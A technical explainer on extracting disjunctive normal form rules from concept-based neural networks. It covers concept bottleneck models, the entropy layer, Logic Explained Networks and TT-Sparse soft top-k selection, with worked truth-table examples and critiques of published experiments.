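# Extracting disjunctive normal form rules from neural networks over learned concepts

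## What is extracted, and from what

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network's behaviour into explicit logical rules. A network computes its answer through long chains of weighted sums, so nobody can tell from the weights why it classified an x-ray as "severe arthritis". A radiologist can read a rule such as "severe if the joint space is narrow and there are bone spurs", disagree with it, and test it on other patients. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers based mainly in Siena, Florence and Cambridge developed a way to extract such rules from networks that classify using named properties. Each rule is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF).

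### Concept bottleneck models

A rule about pixels would be hard for people to interpret, so the raw input is first mapped to concepts, which are properties with a human-readable meaning, such as "has a red wing". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this design its current name. One network, g, maps an input x to k concept scores between 0 and 1, each measuring how strongly a concept is present. A second network, f, maps the scores to a class. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the scores are the only information f receives about the image.

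The idea was about a decade old by then, but end-to-end networks had overtaken the early versions in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed that a small change turns an ordinary deep network into a concept bottleneck. They resized one layer to k neurons and added a loss term that trains each neuron to match one labelled concept. They tested this on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes. On the x-rays, their jointly trained bottleneck predicted the severity grade with a slightly lower root mean square error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the bird photographs, it misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for the standard network.

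The way g and f are trained affects how accurately a concept's name describes what its score encodes. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and isn't exposed to g's mistakes until test time. In sequential training, g is trained first and f then learns from its output. Joint training optimises both at once, so g can shift its concepts towards whatever helps the final classification. On the bird data, joint training scored about four percentage points higher than the other two schemes. The risk is leakage, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes as f relying on extra information in the scores rather than the concepts themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says independent training gives the closest match between concepts and human meaning, with some loss of accuracy. If the score for "bone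 spur" also encodes something else about the x-ray, a rule that uses it will mislead its reader even when the rule's logic matches f perfectly.

A rule that describes the model correctly may still not identify causes. Koh and colleagues let a user overwrite a concept score and watch the prediction change, but they stress that this is an experiment on the model, not the patient. Swelling may predict arthritis well without causing it. A rule containing "swelling" would then describe f correctly but be a poor guide to treatment.

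### Why a formula and not a ranking

A bottleneck shows which concepts a decision is based on, but f, the function that maps those concepts to the decision, can still be opaque. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, object that the usual remedy, scoring the concepts by importance, leaves out how the network combines them.

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Both switches matter equally, as they would if the lamp needed both switches up, or at least one. Of the sixteen possible true/false functions of two inputs, six depend on both inputs and treat them alike. An importance ranking gives a tie for all six, so it can't distinguish between them. Any method that examines concepts one at a time also fails on XOR,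 because if all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, knowing the position of one switch leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off.

A formula separates all these cases, and it has practical advantages too. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), the paper for a software library, gives the example "snow AND tree ↔ wolf", where ↔ means "if and only if". A reader will suspect that the training photographs of wolves shared a background of snow and trees. One can also run a formula on new data and count its errors, which is hard to do with a list of importances.

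### Truth tables and disjunctive normal form

A truth table lists every combination of true and false inputs together with the output. With a for "top switch up" and b for "bottom switch up", the lamp's table has four rows:

| a | b | lamp on | minterm |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | ¬a ∧ ¬b |
| false | true | true | ¬a ∧ b |
| true | false | true | a ∧ ¬b |
| true | true | false | a ∧ b |

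The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for NOT, AND and OR. A literal is a concept or its negation, such as a or ¬a. A term is an AND of literals. A minterm is a term that contains every concept in the table exactly once, and so it describes exactly one row. A DNF is an OR of terms. For the lamp it is

(¬a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b).

Barbiero and colleagues demonstrate their library on XOR. They train a small network on the four rows of the truth table, and the extraction routine returns the formula for XOR.

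Every complete truth table has a DNF, and the proof doubles as the recipe. Take each row whose output is true and write its minterm: the plain concept where the row has "true", the negated concept where it has "false". That minterm is true on its own row. It is false on every other row, because another row differs in at least one concept, and the literal for that concept then fails. Joining the minterms with OR therefore gives a formula that is true on exactly the right rows. (If no row has a true output, the formula is simply "false".)

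A complete truth table over m concepts has 2^m rows, so the 112 bird attributes would need about 5 × 10^33 rows, but there are only 11,788 photographs. Koh and colleagues also cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so that all crows get black wings if most do. This leaves at most 200 different combinations of attributes among the training labels. In practice, one can build only an empirical truth table, which lists the combinations that occur in some dataset, with many rows repeated and most missing. The proof above does not cover the missing rows.

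### The procedure in order

The extraction method of Barbiero and colleagues is typical, and later variants mostly change one step of it.

1. Obtain the concepts. For images, g supplies them, usually after people have labelled a training set. Because labels are expensive, some newer systems take the list of concepts from a language model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* recounts. For tables of measurements, rescaling each column to lie between 0 and 1 may be enough.
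2. Select a few concepts per class, going from k available concepts to m. Here a special first layer, the entropy layer, learns to concentrate its weight on a handful.
3. Threshold. A concept score of 0.5 or more becomes "true" and anything lower "false", and the same goes for the output of f. The score pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (false, true).
4. Tabulate. Run a dataset through the network and write one row per sample.
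5. Write the DNF from the rows whose output is true.
6. Simplify. The formula (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose", since the value of "person" makes no difference.
7. Test the result on samples that played no part in building it. Formula accuracy is how well the formula, used as a classifier, matches the true labels. Fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the network, and formula length is the number of literals in it.

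The last step is necessary because f works on graded scores, so two samples that share a row after thresholding can still get different outputs from the network.

### Where the method comes from

The goal dates from the late 1980s. Gallant (1988) proposed that neural networks could serve as the knowledge bases of expert systems and be built by learning from examples, but extracting the knowledge from them was harder. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a program, KBANN, that turns an expert's rough rules into a network. Ordinary training corrects the network, and an extraction algorithm then recovers improved rules. The modern method keeps two of the paper's assumptions. The first is that each unit is either fully on or fully off, which amounts to thresholding. The second is that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly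 intact, which a concept bottleneck also depends on.

Earlier algorithms by Saito and Nakano and by Fu searched each unit's incoming links for sets strong enough to switch it on. The number of such sets doubles with every added link. Towell and Shavlik also found the output hard to read, because their own version of this search gave about 300 rules on each of two problems from molecular biology. They preferred rules of the form "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". The same problem affects DNF, because a unit that adds up evidence and compares it with a cut-off often behaves like an "M of N" rule, and DNF has to spell out every combination. "3 of 4" takes four terms of three literals each, and "5 of 10" takes 252 terms of five.

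Most of this early work dealt with networks that had a single hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended rule extraction to deeper networks, interpreting them neuron by neuron. The ψ network, which came out of the same tradition, is a small second network that Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues put on top of a classifier's outputs in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation* (2020). They pruned it until each neuron had only q incoming connections, with q as low as 2. A neuron with q inputs has a truth table of 2^q rows, so they could write a DNF for each neuron and substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer, up to the output.

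This makes the whole network legible, but every neuron's rounding error feeds into the next formula, and Barbiero and colleagues judged that the pruning hurt accuracy enough to make a plain decision tree more attractive. In their entropy-based network of 2021, they no longer read individual neurons. They restrict which concepts enter, leave the later layers alone, and tabulate only the inputs and outputs of f. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) then grouped the ψ network and its relatives as Logic Explained Networks (LENs), which map concepts to classes and are designed so that one can read a logic formula off their inputs and outputs.

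Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, points out that extraction in two-valued logic has to approximate because a weighted sum is not in general a true/false connective. Rather than accept this approximation for the sake of a readable rule, Leandro uses a logic with intermediate truth values.

### Three uses of the same network

A LEN can be the classifier itself. It then learns from the true labels, and the formula describes the model that makes the predictions.

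The network f can also be trained to imitate an existing model, b. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) does this by replacing the training labels with b's predictions and changing nothing else. The formula then approximates f, which itself approximates b. If the formula agrees with f on 95% of samples and f agrees with b on 95%, the formula may agree with b on as few as 90%. Measuring fidelity only against f would not reveal this lower agreement.

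In the remaining use, the explaining network learns without labels by maximising the mutual information H(f) − H(f|X), where H(f) is the entropy of its outputs over the whole dataset and H(f|X) is their entropy given the input. Raising H(f) spreads the samples evenly across the outputs, and lowering H(f|X) makes each sample activate just one. The outputs become clusters, and each formula describes which concepts occur together in its cluster.

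The 2020 ψ paper tested this on handwritten digits, using a classifier with twelve outputs, one for each of the ten digits plus "even" and "odd". The extracted rules included "Nine ∧ ¬Even" and a statement that a digit is odd or even but not both. Another rule ended in "Eight ∨ ¬Eight", which is always true. When Ciravegna and colleagues fed the discovered relations back into the classifier's training, the share of digits with all twelve outputs right rose from 31.7% to 46.5% with one labelled example per class, and by about two points with a hundred per class.

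### The "first-order" label

These papers nearly all call their output first-order logic. That is correct on a technicality. First-order logic can talk about several objects and the relations between them, as in "every nest in the picture has a bird near it". The extracted formulas are propositional, built only from whole statements that are true or false of one sample. To get a first-order formula, the ψ paper replaces each true/false variable with a predicate applied to x and puts a single "for all x" in front. For the lamp:

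∀x: lamp(x) ↔ (¬a(x) ∧ b(x)) ∨ (a(x) ∧ ¬b(x)).

There is one variable and no relation between objects, so checking the rule on a given sample takes nothing beyond a truth table.

The connective in the middle matters more in practice. In *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) train for ↔ when the user wants conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and for a one-way arrow when necessary conditions are enough, as in "man only if hand, body and head".

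"For all" also covers different inputs in different rules. In the same paper, the rules found without labels hold for all x in a region X_j, which is defined as the set of inputs on which the rule is true. Such a rule cannot fail, so it is informative only through which inputs the region contains. A class-level rule with ↔ applies to every possible input, including combinations of concepts that never occurred in the data, where it can be wrong.

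## How the network is made to rely on a few concepts

A truth table doubles in length with every concept it includes, so rule extraction is practical only when each class depends on a few concepts. Barbiero and colleagues start their bird classifier from 108 attributes, after dropping those that fewer than ten species share. Their rule for the rhinoceros auklet uses two of them, medium size and buff legs. During training, the entropy layer at the front of f narrows the set of concepts each class depends on.

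### The entropy layer step by step

Each class has its own copy of the layer, with its own weights. Write W_hj for the weight from concept j to hidden neuron h. The relevance of concept j is the L1 norm of its outgoing weights, meaning the sum of their absolute values:

γ_j = Σ_h |W_hj|.

A softmax turns the relevances into shares that are positive and add up to 1:

α_j = exp(γ_j / τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l / τ).

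Because the total is fixed, one concept's share can grow only if the others shrink. A high temperature τ makes the shares nearly equal, while a low τ gives almost all of the total to the concept with the largest share.

With 108 concepts, the average share is below 0.01, and multiplying the inputs by numbers that small would shrink them nearly to zero. The layer therefore divides every share by the largest one, so concept j gets the weight r_j = α_j / max α and the largest weight is always 1. The layer multiplies each concept score c_j by r_j and then applies the usual linear step, which gives hidden neuron h the input Σ_j W_hj r_j c_j plus a bias.

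Nothing so far favours uneven shares. That pressure comes from the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ Σ H(α), with H(α) = −Σ_j α_j ln α_j,

where the sum over H runs over the classes. H is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 when one concept has the whole total and ln k when all k concepts have equal shares, and λ sets the price of spreading out.

The derivative of H with respect to γ_j is −(α_j / τ)(ln α_j + H), so training with the penalty raises the relevance of every concept whose share exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the rest. When all shares are equal, e^(−H) is 1/k. Concepts with large shares therefore gain more until the classification error starts to rise. The factor α_j weakens this effect as a share approaches zero.

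After training, a mask picks the concepts that may appear in the formula, namely those with r_j ≥ 0.5.

### What the mask keeps

The softmax denominators cancel when one share is divided by another, which leaves

r_j = exp(−(γ_max − γ_j) / τ),

where γ_max is the largest relevance. Taking logarithms of r_j ≥ 0.5 gives

γ_max − γ_j ≤ τ ln 2.

So the mask keeps a concept when its relevance is within τ ln 2 of the largest. Barbiero and colleagues set τ to 0.7 for the birds and for a task on intensive-care records, which gives a margin of 0.49. They set it to 5 for handwritten digits and for V-Dem, a dataset of political indicators by country, which gives a margin of 3.47. The *Logic layers* documentation for their software library, PyTorch Explain, lists a default of 0.6, which gives a margin of 0.42.

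Suppose one class has four concepts with relevances 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.5. The table shows how the layer processes them for a single photograph.

| concept | γ | α at τ = 0.7 | r at τ = 0.7 | kept | score in photo | value passed on | r at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black wing | 2.0 | 0.47 | 1.00 | yes | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| hooked bill | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.65 | yes | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
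| white belly | 1.3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | no | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| red crown | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 | no | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.74 |

At τ = 0.7, the formula can mention only "black wing" and "hooked bill". The mask applies only to the formula, so "white belly" still enters f at 37% strength, and for this photograph it contributes more than twice as much as "hooked bill". The rule doesn't show that the belly mattered, and this omission is one source of disagreement between the formula and the network. At τ = 5, the same relevances would keep all four concepts.

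The margin is an absolute amount, but relevance is a sum over hidden neurons and tends to grow with their number, so a temperature that suits one network may not suit a wider one. The intensive-care network had 20 hidden neurons, so its margin of 0.49 amounts to an average difference of 0.024 per connection. The digit network had 10 hidden neurons and a margin of 3.47, or 0.35 per connection. Small weights can also make the mask keep concepts the network can't use, because if the largest relevance is below τ ln 2, even a concept whose outgoing weights are all zero falls within the margin.

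Relevance also doesn't account for later layers. A concept can have a large γ but almost no effect on the answer if it feeds strongly into a hidden neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by a number near zero. Barbiero and colleagues train with weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce the error. This should limit the problem but doesn't rule it out.

The number of concepts that survive results from training and is not set in advance. If the leading concept has share p, every kept concept has at least p/2, so at most 2/p − 1 concepts can survive. A leading concept with more than two-thirds of the total survives alone, while up to eight others can survive with one that has a fifth. Barbiero and colleagues write that masking leaves fewer than k concepts, but their experiment on telling odd digits from even ones is a counterexample. Its ten concepts are the digits themselves,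 and every term of the extracted rule for "odd" includes all ten. With λ = 10⁻⁷ and two classes, the entropy penalty could never exceed 2 × 10⁻⁷ × ln 10, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it barely favored dropping any concepts.

*Interpretable Deep Neural Networks Part 5*, a blog post reviewing the method, warns that the layer may suppress a useful concept before the network has learned anything about it, because the weights r depend on W from the first step of training, when W is still random. The post suggests applying the weighting only after W has settled. But if all relevances start within 0.2 of one another, then at τ = 0.7 no concept starts below r = 0.75, and any of them can recover. The risk is greater at low temperatures or with large initial weights, especially since the entropy penalty amplifies early differences in relevance.

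The post also objects to using one cut-off, 0.5, for concept scores, r and the network's output. Nearly all the published bird rules name several attributes, which contradicts the post's expectation that only one concept per class would have r above 0.5, but the objection to the shared cut-off is fair. A mask cut-off of ε gives a margin of τ ln(1/ε), so at τ = 0.7 moving from 0.5 to 0.1 would widen the margin from 0.49 to 1.61, enough to keep all four concepts in the example. The theory gives no reason to prefer either value. The post would prefer to threshold the product r_j c_j, but this also has a drawback, because with r = 0.65 a bill would count as hooked only if its score were at least 0.77.

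### Entropy compared with an L1 penalty

The usual way to make a network drop inputs is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. It pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, regardless of the other concepts. Adding the same amount to every relevance leaves the shares, and therefore the entropy penalty, unchanged. The entropy penalty acts instead on the differences between relevances, which the mask uses.

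Barbiero and colleagues compare the two penalties on a toy dataset with four true/false features and eight rows. One target, y, is the XOR of x1 and x2. They define the other, z, inconsistently, calling it the OR of x3 and x4 but writing the formula with an AND. Their data table shows OR. (The complements of y and z serve as two further classes.) They train three networks on these rows for 18,000 passes, each with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units:

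- An ordinary network with an L1 penalty lost some of its connections, but its weights did not make clear which feature mattered for which target.
- A network with an entropy layer and an L1 penalty gave readable weights for each class. For y, however, x3 had r ≈ 0.99, although y does not depend on x3.
- A network with an entropy layer and the entropy penalty discarded the irrelevant features, and the extracted formulas matched the true ones.

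This is weak evidence for preferring entropy. Both penalties had λ = 10⁻⁴, but they are on different scales, because the entropy of four shares cannot exceed 1.39 while a sum of absolute weights has no upper limit. A fair test would vary λ for each. The temperature is reported only for the third network, where it was 0.3.

Barbiero and colleagues' explanation for the L1 result, that L1 is too lenient on features uncorrelated with the target, doesn't fit the data either. In their eight rows, y is false whenever x3 is true, and the correlation between them is −1/3, the same size as the +1/3 between x1 and y. The L1 network's use of x3 therefore had a statistical basis, even though x1 and x2 together make x3 redundant. The experiment does show that the entropy penalty found the smaller of two adequate sets of features, which is what a short rule needs.

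In a second experiment, Barbiero and colleagues varied the temperature τ and λ on V-Dem, where the task is to distinguish electoral democracies from other regimes using 82 indices. They tried τ values of 4, 5 and 6 with four values of λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Over the twelve combinations, model accuracy ranged from 94.05% to 94.86%, formula accuracy from 85.5% to 90.2%, and their measure of formula complexity from 1.6 to 3.3. They conclude that τ and λ have only minor effects within this grid.

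Rule complexity did not fall steadily as λ increased a thousandfold, although a larger λ should shorten the rules. Averaged over the three temperatures, complexity was 2.5, 2.3, 2.7 and 2.0 as λ rose. Noise may be hiding the effect. In the main V-Dem experiment, which used τ = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵, the reported complexity was 3.1, but it was 1.6 in the grid at the same settings. That difference is almost as large as the whole range of complexities in the grid. All three temperatures are also high, with margins between 2.8 and 4.2, so the grid does not show what happens near τ = 0.7, the value used for the birds and the intensive-care records.

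### Cutting connections instead of weighting them

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) describes three networks that use pruning, which removes connections outright. The networks differ in whether the pruning applies to each neuron, each input concept or each example.

The ψ network limits every neuron to a few inputs, usually between 2 and 9. During training, an L1 penalty on all layers shrinks the less useful weights, and the procedure deletes the smallest ones halfway through so that the rest can adapt. The output can still depend on many more concepts than any one neuron takes as input. The ψ networks that Barbiero and colleagues used for comparison had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. With three inputs per neuron, up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 concepts can reach the output. With four, the limit is 40, because the first hidden layer has only ten neurons with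 four inputs each.

The μ network prunes input concepts. The L1 penalty applies only to the weights between the concepts and the first hidden layer. For each concept, the procedure takes the L2 norm of its outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), divides it by the largest such norm, and disconnects the concept if the result is below 0.5. It can instead keep a chosen number of top-ranked concepts.

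This cut-off is a ratio, whereas the entropy mask uses a difference. If the relevances in the table above were L2 norms, the μ network would keep "white belly", because 1.3 is 65% of 2.0, and drop only "red crown". Doubling all the norms would not change which concepts are kept. The dropped concepts are also removed from the network itself, so they cannot have a hidden influence on its answers. But relevance still comes from the first layer alone, and all the network's outputs must share one set of concepts. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore train a small separate network for each class when a problem has many classes.

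The pruning method for the ReLU network leaves the trained model unchanged and prunes separately for each example. The network's hidden neurons are rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For a given input, some neurons are at zero and the rest are linear, so the network reduces to an output function σ applied to a single weighted sum, f(c) = σ(Ŵc + b̂). The weights Ŵ depend on which neurons are active. The method keeps the concepts with large weights in Ŵ.

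A network can compute XOR by adding the outputs of two hidden neurons, max(0, c1 − c2) and max(0, c2 − c1). For the input (0.2, 0.7), only the second neuron is active, so the network reduces to c2 − c1 plus a constant. Both concepts have weights of size 1, so both are kept, and the example yields the term ¬c1 ∧ c2. The input (0.6, 0.3) activates the other neuron and yields c1 ∧ ¬c2. In a larger network, two examples of the same class may keep different concepts, so the formula for the class, which joins their terms with OR, can involve many more concepts than any one example does.

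With per-neuron pruning, the ψ network was less than three percentage points behind the ReLU network on each of four classification tasks, although Ciravegna and colleagues write that such pruning strongly reduces classification performance. The pruning did much more harm to the formulas, which agreed with their ψ network on 52% to 77% of test samples, depending on the task, compared with 88% to 99.8% for μ networks. The ReLU network was the most accurate on all four tasks, but its rules for classifying birds had an average complexity of 60.6, compared with 14.7 for the μ network. Of the three methods, removing whole concepts gave the best balance between accuracy and readable rules.

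### Choosing exactly m concepts

None of these methods both fixes m in advance and learns which m concepts to use during ordinary training. The μ network's ranking option comes closest, but it selects concepts only once, using the weights at that point in training. In *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026), the selection can change throughout training. The model consists of small nodes, each of which computes a true/false function of exactly m inputs.

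Giving each concept a score s_i and taking the m highest would fix the number, but training could not improve the scores. A small change in a score usually has no effect at all, and when two concepts do swap places the output jumps. Gradient-based training needs a smooth response. Soegeng and colleagues therefore define soft selection values π_i between 0 and 1, which maximise

Σ π_i s_i + τ Σ H_b(π_i), subject to Σ π_i = m,

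where H_b(π) = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) is the binary entropy, largest at π = ½. Without the entropy part, the best solution would give 1 to the m highest scores and 0 to the rest. The entropy part pulls the values away from these extremes. Adding a multiplier μ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives s_i + τ ln((1 − π_i)/π_i) − μ = 0, and hence

π_i = σ(s_i / τ + c),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function and c = −μ/τ is the number that makes the values add up to m. The sum rises steadily with c, so there is exactly one solution. A search that repeatedly halves the interval brings the error in the sum below 0.001 within 15 steps.

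With scores of 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.5 and m = 2, a temperature of τ = 0.7 gives soft values of 0.70, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.22. At τ = 0.05 they become 1.00, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, which is almost a hard choice. The values sum to 2 in both cases.

The mathematics behind the operator, which Soegeng and colleagues present as new, comes from earlier work. Amos and Yarats (2019), in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, use the same optimisation problem, including the temperature, to pick the best candidates inside a search algorithm. They prove that the soft values approach the hard choice as τ goes to zero, provided that no two scores are equal. The version without a temperature comes from *The Limited Multi-Label Projection Layer* (2019). It differs from an earlier method, the constrained softmax, only in using binary entropy instead of −π ln π alone. TT-Sparse's contribution is to apply the operator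 to rule learning and combine it with a hard choice.

In the forward pass, which computes the network's answer, each node uses only its m top-scoring concepts and gives the rest a weight of exactly zero. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, treats the node as if it had used the soft values π_i. Concept i then receives a signal proportional to x_i w_i, its value times its weight, which is what it would have contributed if selected. As a result, an unselected concept that would have reduced the error can gain score and eventually displace a selected one.

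The operator's derivative shows which concepts are really in competition:

∂π_i / ∂s_j = (1/τ) d_i (δ_ij − d_j / Σ_l d_l), with d_i = π_i(1 − π_i),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Raising one score raises that concept's soft value and lowers the others by the same total amount. The factor d_i is largest at π_i = ½ and close to zero near 0 or 1. In the example at τ = 0.05, only the second and third concepts have any noticeable d, so the other two are effectively frozen. At τ = 0.7 all four can still move, but the soft values are then a poor description of the hard choice that the node actually makes. Soegeng and colleagues accordingly list the dependence on τ as a limitation, and they tune it for each dataset among 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05.

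To test whether the mechanism helps, they keep the nodes and the extraction procedure fixed and change only how each node gets its inputs. One alternative uses L0 gates, which are random on/off gates on each connection, with a penalty for open gates. Another trains with an L1 penalty and then prunes small weights until extraction is feasible. The last keeps exactly m inputs per node, as the mechanism does, but chooses those with the largest weights after L1 training. The table gives the best result for each method from which they could extract rules, with the number of literals in brackets. The scores for heart, diabetes and yeast are AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For abalone, a regression task, the score is R², the share of variance explained.

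| method | heart | diabetes | yeast | abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft top-k | 0.931 (11) | 0.829 (7) | 0.826 (110) | 0.512 (61) |
| L0 gates | 0.893 (55) | 0.757 (11) | 0.811 (123) | about 0 (1) |
| L1 and pruning | 0.902 (155) | 0.676 (17) | 0.798 (96) | 0.152 (3) |
| largest weights | 0.904 (321) | 0.716 (20) | 0.812 (133) | 0.152 (4) |

Soft top-k has the best score on all four datasets and the shortest rules on heart and diabetes. L1 with pruning produces somewhat shorter rules on yeast, and on abalone the other methods produce short rules because they predict so badly. L0 gates yield rules in only three of five runs on diabetes, and on abalone only at the strongest penalty, when the model has stopped predicting anything. Soegeng and colleagues argue that a network trained without a limit spreads information over all its connections, so later pruning destroys what it has learned.

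The comparison with keeping the largest weights is the most informative, because both methods end with the same number of inputs per node. Soegeng and colleagues attribute the gap to learning the selection scores separately from the weights. But their method restricts the inputs throughout training, while the other restricts them only afterwards, which could also explain the gap. Choosing the largest weights at every training step would separate the two explanations.

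Across 28 datasets, soft top-k generally predicted better than a design in which each of a node's m slots selects its own input. In that design, two slots can select the same concept, which wastes a place in the truth table.

### What each method guarantees

The methods differ in what the user can fix before training and in what happens to the concepts that the rule leaves out.

| method | fixed in advance | concepts in the truth table | can omitted concepts affect the output? |
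|---|---|---|---|
| entropy layer | τ and λ | anywhere from 1 to k | yes, at reduced strength |
| ψ network | inputs per neuron | limited per neuron | no |
| μ network | cut-off, or m itself | 1 to k, or exactly m | no |
| ReLU network | cut-off for each example | varies by example | yes |
| soft top-k | m | m per node | no |

The entropy penalty favors using few concepts but sets no limit. A class can still use twelve if they reduce the classification error enough, and the user learns the size of the truth table only afterwards. The μ network's cut-off doesn't limit the number either, but it ensures that the network uses nothing outside the table. Soft top-k fixes the number in advance and provides the same guarantee. If a node has six true/false inputs, one can run it on all 64 combinations and record every output, including those for combinations that never occurred in the data.

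The guarantee applies to each node rather than each class, because a TT-Sparse model can have up to 50 nodes, each with its own m inputs, and its final layer also uses the original features directly. Pruning after training may leave a node with fewer than m inputs. The user also has to choose m without knowing how many inputs per node the problem requires. For example, if m = 1, no single node can represent the staircase lamp's XOR.

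## From the truth table to a short formula

Once the m concepts that a class depends on have been selected, writing the rule requires no further training. But thresholding discards information that the network used, and simplifying the formula can add claims that nobody has checked. Six invented samples show both effects.

### Six samples in a table

Suppose a network decides whether a bird belongs to some species, and selection has kept two concepts, a ("has a crest") and b ("has a red wing"). Six photographs give the following scores and outputs. The cut-off is 0.5 for all scores and outputs.

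| sample | score for a | score for b | output | a | b | output after thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 | true | false | true |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | true | false | true |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | false | true | true |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | false | false | false |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 | true | false | false |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | false | true | true |

The last three columns are the empirical truth table. In general it has one line per sample and m + 1 columns, one for each selected concept and one for the output. Counting the repeated lines gives a shorter version:

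| a | b | samples | output true | output false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| false | true | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| false | false | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| true | true | 0 | – | – |

An ordinary truth table has exactly one output for each combination. Here the combination "a and not b" has two, because sample 5 only just clears the cut-off for a and the network gives it a different output from samples 1 and 2. Any formula over a and b must give these three birds the same output, so it can match at most five of the six outputs. Dropping columns can also cause conflicts, because two birds that differ only in a dropped concept then share a combination but may have different outputs.

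The combination "a and b" has no output at all. Nobody photographed a crested bird with red wings.

### Formulas for one sample and for a class

For a single sample with a positive output, the formula is the minterm of its row. Sample 3 gives ¬a ∧ b, "no crest, and a red wing". This describes the bird rather than the reason for the network's answer, because we can't tell from one row whether the missing crest mattered. Ciravegna and colleagues call such a single-sample formula an example-level explanation. They also allow formulas for any set of positive samples, formed by joining the samples' minterms with OR and discarding repeats.

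Taking all the positive samples gives the formula for the class. Samples 1 and 2 contribute the same minterm, as do samples 3 and 6, so the result is

(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b),

which is exclusive or. It matches the network on five samples and fails on sample 5.

Every sample with a positive output has its minterm in the formula, so on the data used to build it, the formula is true wherever the network's output is positive. It can be wrong only by being true where the output is negative, and this happens only on rows with conflicting outputs. One positive sample is enough to include a row. If 99 of 100 birds on a row had negative outputs, the formula would still include the row and be wrong about all 99.

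Barbiero and colleagues write the finished rule as ∀ĉ: φ(ĉ) ↔ f̄(ĉ), where ĉ is a combination of thresholded concepts, φ is the formula and f̄ is the thresholded output. This requires f̄ to have a single value for each combination, which it doesn't for "a and not b". They suggest splitting a concept into finer ones to separate samples that share a row.

Each class has its own table, so an input can satisfy the formulas for several classes or for none. Suppose the network has a second output for "not this species", equal to one minus the first. Its positive samples are 4 and 5, which give (¬a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b), or ¬b. A crested bird without red wings satisfies both class formulas, and a crested bird with red wings satisfies neither.

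The published rules for intensive-care patients have the same defect. Barbiero and colleagues' rule for recovery requires no liver disease, no stroke and no cancer, while their rule for non-recovery requires either cancer or both high age and an abnormal value for intravenous fluids on the first day. An old patient with none of the three diseases but an abnormal fluid value satisfies both rules, and a young stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither.

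Ciravegna and colleagues also join the formulas of all classes with OR to get a statement that holds for every sample, then rewrite it as an AND of ORs. For the six birds this gives ¬a ∨ ¬b, meaning that no bird has both a crest and red wings. This is a fact about which birds were photographed, not about how the network tells the species apart.

### Which terms to keep

A class with many positive rows gets a long formula, and some of those rows may come from a single unusual sample. Barbiero and colleagues therefore rank the minterms by support, the number of samples for which a term is true, and add them one at a time as long as validation accuracy improves. Ciravegna and colleagues also favour frequent terms to avoid "explanation overfitting", in which noisy minterms from outliers enter the rule.

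In the example, a ∧ ¬b has a support of 3 and ¬a ∧ b has a support of 2. There is no validation set, so the six network outputs are used instead. The empty formula, which is always false, matches two of them. Adding a ∧ ¬b raises the number of matches to three, and adding ¬a ∧ b raises it to five, so both terms stay.

Each sample belongs to exactly one row, so adding a minterm changes the formula's answer on that row alone. The formula then gets the row's positive samples right and its negative samples wrong, so the gain is the number of positives minus the number of negatives, regardless of the other terms. This is two minus one for the first term and two minus zero for the second. Plain accuracy is therefore highest when the formula keeps every row on which most validation samples are positive, and one pass over the table finds these rows.

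Adding terms in order of support can do worse if the procedure stops at the first term that doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose one row has 100 validation samples, 45 of them positive, and the next row has 40, all positive. Adding the first row's term would reduce the number of correct answers by ten, so the procedure would stop before reaching the second, which would have added forty.

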